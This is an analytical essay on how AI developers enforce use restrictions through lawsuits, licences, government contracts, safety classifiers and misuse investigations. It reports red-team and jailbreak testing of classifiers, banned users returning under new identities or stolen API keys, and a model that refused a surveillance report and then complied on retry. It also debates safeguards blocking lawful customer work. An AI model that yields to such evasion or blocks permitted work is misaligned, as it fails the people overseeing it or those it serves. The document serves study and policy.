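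The case is still a poor test of a use restriction. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the defendants used stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI Service and generated thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued under hacking, anti-circumvention, trademark and racketeering laws, and brought state claims for trespass and interference with contracts. It did not sue for breach of contract. It also included three users who had entered the system unlawfully but did not appear to have made any forbidden content. Its main complaint was therefore the break-in, and a paying customer who signs in properly and then breaks the policy has done nothing comparable.

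The suit produced results that an account suspension could not. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that a judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website the company described as instrumental to the scheme. Microsoft said the first filing also helped it gather more information about the network. By February 2025 it could name four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Collecting damages from them could be difficult.

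Similarly, in a music piracy case, Spotify and several music companies won a $322 million judgment against the online library Anna's Archive, which never appeared in court. Bloomberg Law's *Spotify, Publishers Win $322 Million From Illicit Liberian Site* (2026) reported that they were unlikely ever to receive the money. But the judgment also ordered hosting and internet companies to effectively shut the sites down. An order that binds local intermediaries may be more useful than any award of money when the defendant is distant or anonymous.

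In February 2026, Anthropic alleged a more direct breach of its terms. It said three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to train their own models (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026)). Anthropic called for "rapid, coordinated action" by industry and policymakers (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI took a similar complaint to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

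Both companies thus appealed to government over a term they had written themselves. That fits Henderson and Lemley's view that bans on training competitors are the least enforceable terms. Henderson and Lemley also think bypassing a login gives a developer better-tested legal grounds, so the use of fraudulent accounts might support a stronger claim, although the defendants would still be in China.

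Henderson and Lemley's observation therefore still holds in a narrow form. Microsoft obtained a court order against people who abused an AI service, but its case relied on their use of stolen credentials. Neither that case nor the public complaints about Chinese developers tested whether a court would make an authorised customer pay damages for using a model for a forbidden purpose.

### WhatsApp against NSO

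WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, has taken a claim for breach of its terms much further. In October 2019 it sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells the spyware Pegasus to governments, for exploiting a flaw in WhatsApp to deliver spyware to about 1,400 users.

NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the foreign governments it worked for. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in November 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in January 2023, according to Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*. After more than three years, the courts had settled only that the case could go ahead. NSO then failed to produce evidence the court had ordered, including the full Pegasus code, and Judge Phyllis Hamilton sanctioned the company.

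In December 2024 the judge ruled for WhatsApp without a trial on liability. She found that NSO had broken federal and Californian hacking laws by exceeding its authorised access to WhatsApp's servers, and that it had breached its contract with WhatsApp. MediaPost's *Spyware Company NSO Unlawfully Hacked WhatsApp, Judge Rules* reports that WhatsApp's terms prohibited sending "harmful code" and collecting information without authority. According to ThePrint, the breach also included reverse-engineering the app.

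In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. In October the judge reduced the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. According to Scroll.in's *US court bans NSO Group from using spyware to target WhatsApp users*, she reasoned that courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious".

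Even the reduced award was larger than the contract claim alone could have supported. California does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract alone, so that part of the award depended on the hacking claims. The $444,000 compensated WhatsApp, although NSO's targets included journalists and dissidents who had far more to lose. A developer suing over a forbidden use of its model would likewise recover its own losses, not those of the people harmed, and might have no hacking claim to support punitive damages.

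The injunction in the same October ruling matters more. It permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO evidently feared such an order, warning that it could "force NSO out of business", according to SC Media's *Court cuts NSO Group’s damages to Meta by 97%*. The judge relied on the harm to a business that offers its customers privacy, CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports. A developer that sells its model as safe could try a similar argument. The judge did not extend the injunction to Facebook, Instagram or Threads, because Meta had not shown enough evidence of similar harm there.

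Enforcing the order still depends on someone noticing a violation. Courthouse News reported that WhatsApp sought a broad injunction because Pegasus was designed to be undetectable and WhatsApp could not anticipate every method of attack. NSO has also appealed the findings, the damages and the injunction. The parties were still filing briefs in mid-2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

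WhatsApp could identify a single corporate opponent, prove technical intrusions on its own servers, and pay lawyers for six years. With those advantages, it obtained an order that the opposing company considered a threat to its own survival. Few developers suing over a forbidden prompt would have evidence as good, and most small companies could not have afforded to reach trial. The case lets rich plaintiffs credibly threaten companies with a business to lose, but gives them much less leverage over a user who can disappear.

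### Llama and the limits of a licence

The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce its licence by suspending accounts, because people can run the model without one. Users can also remove any filter the developer supplies, since the model runs on their own machines. If a user ignores the licence, the developer can only sue or threaten to sue.

Requiring people to click their agreement to a licence may achieve little, as Meta's Llama models show. Meta now requires this of people who download Llama from its official source, but users regularly re-upload open-weight models elsewhere with the licence changed or missing. Someone who gets a copy that way has no contract with the developer. The developer could pursue that person for infringement if copyright protected the weights, so Henderson and Lemley's doubts about that protection matter most here. In 2023, Meta tried copyright takedown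 notices against unofficial copies of the first Llama model, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

Llama's acceptable use policy also prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built ChatBIT, a tool for military dialogue and question answering, on an early Llama model. The researchers described it as a possible aid to intelligence work and operational decisions. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and violated its policy. It added that a single outdated model was irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI.

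A lawsuit would have been close to futile. Meta would first have had to show that the researchers accepted the licence, and then overcome the doubts about copyright. An army institute also has a much better claim to immunity than NSO, a private company acting for governments. Even if Meta had won, a Chinese court would have had little reason to enforce an American judgment against the Chinese army, and the researchers would still have had the weights.

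The licence did seem to restrain people willing to ask permission. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would make an exception to its policy and let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. An American defence company with lawyers and government customers had reason to wait for that exception, while the Chinese researchers had apparently gone ahead without one. If that is typical, an open-weight licence mostly restricts the users a developer has least reason to worry about.

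Legislators have nonetheless started to rely on such licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark AI-generated content so that it can be traced, and to require licensees by contract to keep that function. A provider that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much if the licence is unenforceable. Their criticism seems slightly too strong, because the Act itself also requires a licensee to stop using the system once the provider revokes the licence, so that duty doesn't depend on the contract alone. However, the duty does not clearly apply to someone who took a copy without any licence.

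The two authors would rather have legislatures prohibit harmful uses directly. They cite a 2024 suit that the San Francisco City Attorney brought under state law over websites that used open image models to create sexual images of people without their consent. The licences of such models typically prohibit that use, but a public authority doesn't need a contract with the defendant or a financial loss of its own to bring such a suit.

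### When the customer is the government

A government customer is easy to identify and able to pay, which removes two of the difficulties above. But the rules for suing it favour continued supply.

Most federal purchases fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, explains that the Regulation's standard disputes clause requires a contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is finally resolved. A developer that concludes an agency is using its model for forbidden surveillance can file a claim, but it must keep supplying the model in the meantime. If it stops, it will probably be in material breach itself, and the stoppage would harm its performance record, which officials consult when they award later contracts.

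A developer that wins its claim usually receives damages, as Tillipman notes. Proving loss is even harder here, because the agency has paid for the model and the developer may have lost almost nothing. Damages also would not undo the surveillance.

A contract can give an AI vendor a legal claim it would not otherwise have. Tillipman points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights. If its contract repeats the constitutional limit, however, OpenAI could treat a violation as a breach. The people under surveillance might never learn enough to sue, so a vendor with that right could be the only party able to object, though it is less certain that the vendor would sue its own customer.

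The Pentagon's July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are "other transaction" agreements, which the department uses for research and prototypes outside its standard procurement rules. The statute that governs disputes over ordinary government contracts does not apply to them. The parties can copy its procedures into the agreement, but Tillipman stresses that they are not required to. They have only the remedies and termination rights they negotiated.

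This lets a vendor negotiate terms that an ordinary procurement contract may not allow. It could ask for the right to suspend one disputed use while the rest of the service continues, with a quick decision by someone both sides trust. If the agreement copies the duty to keep performing, the vendor should also have it include an exception for forbidden uses. Without these terms, the vendor may have no agreed way to enforce its restriction.

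If the developer sells through an integrator, its contract is with a private company, and Trope notes that commercial contracts seldom require a vendor to keep working during a dispute. In theory, the developer might be able to suspend service to the integrator faster than to the Pentagon. But the integrator may have its own duty to keep supplying the government, which would give it a strong reason to demand the same commitment from the developer before signing.

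Termination comes only after the forbidden use has begun, and it may not be immediate. Washington Technology notes that OpenAI has not disclosed whether it must first give notice or allow the department time to correct a breach. If it must do either, the forbidden use could continue during that period.

A vendor that wants to stop work under a contract may have to wait until the contract runs out. More than 3,000 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which the company used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, and asked Google to cancel the work. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel. The company kept working under the contract and chose not to seek the next one.

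## Building the limit into the model and its deployment

Delay usually favours the government customer in a contract dispute, but it favours the vendor when the vendor's software blocks the request, because the customer then gets no result and has to decide whether to complain.

Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing models shows why a developer might build a limit into the model or its deployment. Henderson and Lemley think courts are especially unlikely to enforce a term of this kind. In June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that look for work on frontier language models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's abilities and safety tests, this avoids "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Flagged requests go to an older model, so Anthropic can restrict this use without having to prove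 a loss in court.

### One request through the layers

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks Claude Fable 5.2 to write an exploit for a browser flaw, meaning code that uses the flaw to take over a machine.

Anthropic already limits access to the version of its model most likely to comply with harmful requests. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

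The application is an identity check. A company that tests its clients' defences could apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and a drug researcher through a similar programme for the life sciences. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that enterprise customers outside the Cyber Verification Program can get narrower access to Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. An identity check can't stop an approved user who later uses the model for a different purpose, or someone who steals an approved user's password.

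The person in the example has not applied, so the request goes to Fable, on servers that Anthropic or a cloud partner runs. Hosting the model there keeps the user from changing or removing the other controls, though it doesn't block anything by itself.

In June, Anthropic described a two-step classifier check. A probe, a small calculation on the numbers the model produces internally, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two scores together determine whether to block the conversation. Fable 5.2's classifiers block exploit generation, among other things.

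In most Claude applications the request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up this fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, including trained refusals. Even if every other control fails, the fallback limits the harm because Opus 4.8's help is worth much less than the stronger model's. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off produced a full working exploit in 88.4 per cent of 250 trials, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8 per cent.

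### What trained refusals stop

Classifiers cover only a few subjects, so for most of an acceptable use policy the technical protection is the model's own training. Anthropic tested this training with single messages that were harmful or clearly broke its policy, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Mythos 5, running without classifiers, responded harmlessly to 97.09 per cent of them, and Fable 5, with its classifiers on, to 96.94 per cent. The gap is within the margin of error, so the classifiers made no measurable difference across these areas.

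Instructions made a larger difference. Anthropic's chat product starts each conversation with a standing set of instructions, called a system prompt. With it, Fable 5 gave a harmless response to 98.51 per cent of the harmful messages, which halved the failures. But refusals of harmless messages on sensitive subjects rose from 0.01 per cent to 0.49 per cent. An integrator that builds a product on the model writes its own system prompt, which may not include those instructions.

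### How well classifiers hold up

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes an early version of Anthropic's system, in which one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output as it appeared. The developers trained both on artificial examples they generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The system needed 23 per cent more computing power and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic, which made it hard to deploy widely.

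In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four safeguard designs at Anthropic. They asked testers to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works on most questions in a subject. The eight target questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

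| Design | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap classifier first, then a costlier one for suspicious traffic | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
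| A probe first, then the probe and a classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the best-supported result. If the first design cost as much to run as the 2025 version, the last design adds less than one per cent to the cost of running the model.

The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the last design, and at the third design's rate they would have expected one or two. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. About 1,700 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak for the last design.

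The refusal rates are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens, and a virologist would be refused far more often. They also come from classifiers for a narrow subject. Fable 5's classifiers cover much more, and at launch they sent users to the older model in just under 5 per cent of sessions, according to Anthropic. A session contains many requests, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the refusal rates, but broader coverage flags more innocent work.

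The tests of Fable 5's cyber classifiers used long tasks, in which the model works through many steps with software tools. On a benchmark where models try to build exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They took 27 turns on average, so the model had often done a good deal of work by then.

That benchmark doesn't include a determined attacker. To simulate one, Anthropic had another model try to get Fable 5 to carry out short offensive tasks. The attacking model had up to 400 turns and could go back whenever a safeguard blocked it. It completed 5 per cent of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 per cent with Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent with Opus 4.7. Most of the tasks were simple, and some had legitimate uses.

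Human testers did less well in a public competition with prizes. In about 100,000 attempts, they found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. But they were attacking similar safeguards on a different model, Opus 4.8, and couldn't automate their attempts or rewind after a block. A private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got further. Within hours, its team found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, the team could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task from it, but not reliably a whole task. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand top experts for "several days of continuous attack". A safeguard that holds for days protects well against casual misuse, but against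 a state or a well-funded criminal group it mainly gives the vendor time to notice the attack.

Events after the launch support this modest reading. A jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that a new classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure measures performance against a technique Anthropic already knew about, so it is a poor guide to how the classifier would handle new ones.

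Anthropic has since reduced the number of harmless requests it blocks. By September, its biology classifiers fired 85 per cent less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than at launch, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Virology and toxicology remained off limits (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In early testing in November, Fable 5.2 had about 55 per cent fewer blocks than its predecessor. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as strong.

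A classifier can block fewer requests because it has become more accurate or because the vendor now forbids less. Both happened here. Part of September's fall in cyber blocks came from a decision to let Fable look for software flaws, though still not write exploits for them. Someone judging a vendor's figures should ask for the rules that applied at each date and for the results of the same attack tests on each version.

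### When the text doesn't show the harm

Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever reads them, so a classifier can detect the forbidden content from the answer alone. Exploit code is a harder case because defenders write it too, but a classifier can still recognise the code.

Many other restricted uses produce text that looks ordinary. A good phishing email resembles a real message from a bank. A summary of a building's layout, occupants and daily routine could help someone plan a rescue, a training exercise or an air strike.

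The Pentagon analyst's query about purchased location records would easily pass through the same layers. The analyst works for an approved customer and so would pass the identity check, and a bare request for a list of phones contains nothing for a classifier to flag. A model trained to refuse such uses might do so if the analyst explained the purpose. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 declined when a user asked it to infer people's ethnicity from identity-check selfies in order to apply different fraud checks to different groups. But analysts seldom have a reason to explain why they want a list, and they aren't trying to evade the safeguards when they leave the purpose out.

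For work with both good and bad uses, Anthropic blocks the whole subject and lets professionals apply for an exemption. This suits biology, where relatively few customers need the blocked subjects and a researcher's credentials make a harmful purpose less likely. It doesn't suit surveillance, because an intelligence analyst's credentials show that the analyst has the data and the authority to do what the restriction forbids. Blocking all analysis of location data would also remove much of what the department is paying for.

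A drafter could instead restrict something the software can measure, for example by keeping the model disconnected from bulk commercial datasets or capping the number of people whose records one task may cover. These rules would also stop some permitted work, and the vendor can apply them only if it controls the connection between the model and the data. If an integrator such as Palantir builds the system, it probably controls that connection, so its contract would have to contain the rules.

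### What cloud-only hosting rules out

OpenAI supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud. Its strongest technical claim is that this arrangement could not power fully autonomous weapons, because they "would require edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the device itself. A drone that has to choose targets after an enemy jams its radio link can't get an answer from a distant server. Withholding the model's weights from such a drone is a real barrier that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the law.

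Cloud-only hosting rules out weapons that carry the model on board. But a weapon with a working link could in principle act on instructions from a model in a data centre, since not every weapon has to react within a fraction of a second. To prevent that, OpenAI has to rely on its contract, its classifiers and the staff it assigns to the project.

A cloud model can also contribute to lethal force without controlling a weapon. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven system, was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign. This is not a fully autonomous weapon if an officer examines each proposal properly, but if officers approve long lists in seconds, the model has in effect chosen the targets. A classifier reading the proposals could not distinguish these cases, because they differ in what the officer does afterwards.

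OpenAI also says that its architecture lets it "independently verify" that the department does not cross its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. That is plausible for a request that openly asks the model to fire a weapon without approval, but much less so for the location query or the target list. Hosting the model does let the vendor add a control when it learns of a new problem, which a developer can no longer do after handing over the weights.

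### Government versions

Some restrictions designed for the public make little sense for an army. Anthropic's updated test prompts on violence cover weapons selection, surveying a location and avoiding detection. Training a model to decline such requests protects the public, but infantry planners ask about these things as part of their job. A military customer therefore has a legitimate reason to want a version that refuses fewer requests.

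Vendors have differed on whether to loosen their models' restrictions for the Pentagon. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that Google and xAI accepted "all lawful use" on the Pentagon's internal AI platform and removed some restrictions in their models. OpenAI accepted the same clause for that platform but supplied ordinary ChatGPT with its standard guardrails. For its later classified deployment, OpenAI said it would not provide models with "guardrails off" and criticised unnamed competitors for relying mainly on usage policies. The disputed document, which contains a request to OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", suggests that the department wanted fewer guardrails.

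A vendor can relax some refusals and keep the rest. In its life sciences programme, Anthropic adjusts the biology safeguards for approved researchers and leaves the others in place. It enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. A military version could answer questions about weapons and tactics while still refusing to build profiles of named Americans. Someone reviewing a government version needs a list of the safeguards the vendor has changed and test results for the changed model, because results for the public model could be badly misleading.

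### If the safety stack blocks a lawful use

Tillipman asks whether OpenAI's safety stack or its "all lawful purposes" clause takes precedence when the two conflict. The published text leaves this unclear, and each side could find support in it. Use of the model is subject to both "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could argue that its classifiers are one of those protocols. The department could reply that the phrase refers to its own procedures, and that a mission is an operational requirement.

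In the short term, the block would hold. Because OpenAI runs the software, the analyst would get no answer while the lawyers argued. Over a longer period the department has more leverage, since it can press for looser settings or take its work elsewhere. Altman seems to expect this. In remarks to staff that Tillipman quotes, he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the department whatever it wanted. If he is right, the technical limit will last only while OpenAI's models are good enough for the department to tolerate it.

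The department's objection is partly about reliability. A commander has to know before an operation whether a tool will work, and it is hard to predict how classifiers will treat borderline requests. ALICE, one of the outside firms that tested Fable 5's safeguards, found that they blocked such requests inconsistently. A block can also interrupt a long task. Anthropic disclosed in a note to its Fable 5.1 results on a set of computer tasks that the model scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened. Vendors also update their classifiers, so a request that worked last month may fail today.

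Business customers have the same problem. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the analyst firm Forrester's advice to corporate buyers, describes the safeguards as a control that customers depend on but "don't operate".

Vendors also worry about reliability, but for a different reason. According to Albergotti, Anthropic's leaders feared that the military would use the models where the technology was unreliable or could endanger lives. A model's refusal to propose a target may delay an operation, but a wrong target may get people killed, and a customer with an unrestricted version has one fewer check against that error.

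A contract can remove much of this conflict without deciding who is right. The parties could list the subjects the safety stack will block and test the stack on a sample of the department's tasks before deployment. The vendor could promise to give notice before tightening a classifier and to provide security-cleared staff who can quickly lift a mistaken block. Fable's developer interface already returns a category with each refusal, which would help those staff find the cause.

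When the vendor deliberately blocks a lawful use that the customer wants, the contract still needs to state explicitly that the block is not a breach. If the department refuses to sign such a term, the vendor at least learns before deployment that its safety stack will operate only as long as the customer tolerates it.

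## Detecting breaches and cutting off customers

A safety stack blocks only what it detects, so a provider has to find many breaches after they happen. How quickly it finds them depends on the records it keeps and on whether anyone alerts it to suspected breaches.

### How a provider finds misuse

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company gets leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, and public information. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was, then ban the accounts.

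In May 2026, a biology classifier flagged and blocked a request for help with a grant application, according to Anthropic's latest threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can also help people develop vaccines, and the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request. But reviewers investigated further because the research was to take place at a military institute, and they found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

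Links between accounts help detect breaches when each request looks innocent. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that seemed independent but shared one hosting setup, which investigators traced to a single Claude account. In another case, the people running a reseller account logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. Without such links, a banned customer who returns under a new name looks like a new customer.

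Outsiders supply some of the best leads. Anthropic's report describes nine influence operations, meaning covert efforts to manipulate public opinion, and credits outside tips for two of them. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, pointed the company to a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI passed on a tip that led to a political campaign in Kenya. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that started with a lead from WhatsApp. A messaging service sees how a scam reaches its victims, which the model's provider usually doesn't.

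Many of the users in these reports revealed who they were. Iranian propagandists hid their location with virtual private networks (VPNs) and foreign phone numbers, but told Claude their institutions and roles. A user in China said he was an information security officer for the state. The reports therefore probably over-represent careless users, and a careful one could have done the same work without appearing in them.

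### What a provider cannot see

Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests or the model's answers. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators have no history to examine later. The virology platform used such a service to hide its content. Its developers also worked through ordinary accounts and grey-market resellers, and Anthropic apparently learned much of what it knows about the operation from those accounts. The company concluded that it can't offer advanced biology capabilities safely without keeping some data and checking who its users are.

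Cloud hosts have a similar problem with stored files. A customer can encrypt its data with keys that only it holds, so the host can measure the data but not read it. In a sovereign cloud, which a government controls, the developer may not even get the measurements unless its contract entitles it to them. On a classified network, the customer decides what the provider's cleared staff may look at.

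Selling a model through another company hides the end user from the developer. One reseller account on Claude served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic says no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. An integrator such as Palantir can unintentionally hide a use in the same way if the developer receives only fragments of a task.

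Attackers can also use an honest customer's account by stealing its API key, which works like a password for software connecting to a model. Criminals stole one company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed his traffic with the owners' traffic. A provider that bans the account in such a case cuts off the victim of the theft.

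The provider also can't see how a model's output is used once the user takes it elsewhere. A consultant in Mali, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to write the software for a national phone surveillance system. The finished system ran on local machines with a different model, so Anthropic received no records of its searches.

Several of these gaps could combine in the case of the Pentagon analyst with purchased location records, since the work would run on a classified network and perhaps through an integrator. The vendor's ordinary methods would probably miss that breach, so a drafter who wants to detect it has to secure access to logs before signing.

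### What the threat reports record

Anthropic's September report describes just over 40 cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include ten surveillance cases, six involving conventional weapons and five involving biology. The company chose them as its most notable and novel cases, so they are weak evidence of how common misuse is.

The report gives no total for banned accounts, and the number varies widely from case to case. Anthropic banned one account over the system in Mali, 16 over two Iranian surveillance units, and nearly 5,000 fake accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities. Alibaba's accounts would make up most of the sum of these figures. A Russian team that was building software for attack drones had nine accounts, but it used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

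Neither this report nor OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives a standard measure of time to detection, but a few dates allow rough estimates. The Russian drone team started in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic stopped it by the end of August at the latest. A researcher working on dangerous strains of bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic says it caught the French agency's fake news network early, but the network had already published at least 8,913 articles.

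How much an actor had achieved before the ban is more informative than the number of accounts:

| Case in Anthropic's report | What the actor had achieved | What the ban changed |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling of social media users in Iran and the Gulf | A pilot, with no evidence of later stages used on real targets | Stopped work on Claude at an early stage |
| French agency's fake news sites | Thousands of articles, little real readership | Removed the main writing tool |
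| Hacker targeting European political groups | Access inside at least 14 of 42 targets | Came after the theft and publication of personal records |
| Weapons group in Yemen | A rocket test that apparently failed | Left the group with an offline simulation toolkit |
| Phone surveillance system in Mali | A system designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards | Had no effect on the deployed system |

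Anthropic says that in its weapons cases, "disrupted" means it banned every linked account and thereby shut down the whole operation. That definition is too generous in the Yemeni group's case, because the ban ended the group's access to Claude but its engineers kept the offline toolkit they had already built.

The report describes failures that occurred before the bans. Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials on suppressing unrest, then produced one on a further attempt, naming ten private citizens as targets for control. In a related case, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. The biology classifier also did little to block two toxin projects, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known biological weapons, not to stop research on new compounds.

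OpenAI's reports cover fewer cases at a time. OpenAI (2025) says it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Its June 2026 report describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that posted about American data centres and tariffs and drew almost no response. The company also banned a Russian group that promoted a fake expert institute based in Israel. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this campaign seems to have reached fairly small audiences.

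OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), the latest report found, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a six-level scale of public reach, the first it had disrupted at that level. The Iranian operators had placed almost 100 articles under invented bylines.

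Yet the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. They had also set up a research centre in Latin America, and its local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Those employees, not a model, seem to have produced much of the centre's published work, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Banning the accounts took away the tool the operators used for their reports but left others to deal with the research centre.

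### Customers who come back or go elsewhere

The operator of the virology platform regained access to Claude within days of the May ban. Within weeks the platform's developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while their customers still reached Claude through partners that kept no data. The developers also changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. One of their software tests failed if any such question reached Claude.

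Large companies have been just as persistent. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of training on Claude's answers, and named all three again in September. They had already used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts by the first accusation, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek over two weeks in July and more than 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, compared with 16 million for all three companies in February's accusation. Better detection may account for some of the increase, but neither the bans nor the publicity stopped these companies.

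Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. A company that can buy accounts in bulk can treat replacing banned ones as a routine expense. Anthropic has responded by trying to trace whole networks of accounts to one organisation and by requiring suspicious users to prove their identity, which should make each replacement account more expensive.

OpenAI has had returning users too. *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier and then caught using its models again. The operators were also making videos with other companies' tools. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says OpenAI increasingly finds such actors using several models.

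Some users leave a product because it has become harder to misuse. Employees of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable after its safeguards spoiled their results. They switched to an older Claude model and to a rival American company's best model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. The restriction protected Fable, but part of the problem moved to a competitor.

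OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The wider programme behind the campaign used Chinese models that ran on its own machines.

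Substitution was therefore easy, but the campaign achieved little. None of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the user's own report said that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. OpenAI's refusal probably contributed less to the campaign's failure than the platforms did. OpenAI learned of the outcome only because the user still had an account. A provider that bans someone at the first forbidden request may never find out what they did next, though letting a dangerous user keep their account to watch them is hard to justify.

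### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

When the customer is a government ministry, the provider knows who it is dealing with, and the ministry doesn't disappear and return under a false name. The provider may still be unable to tell whether the ministry is keeping to the terms.

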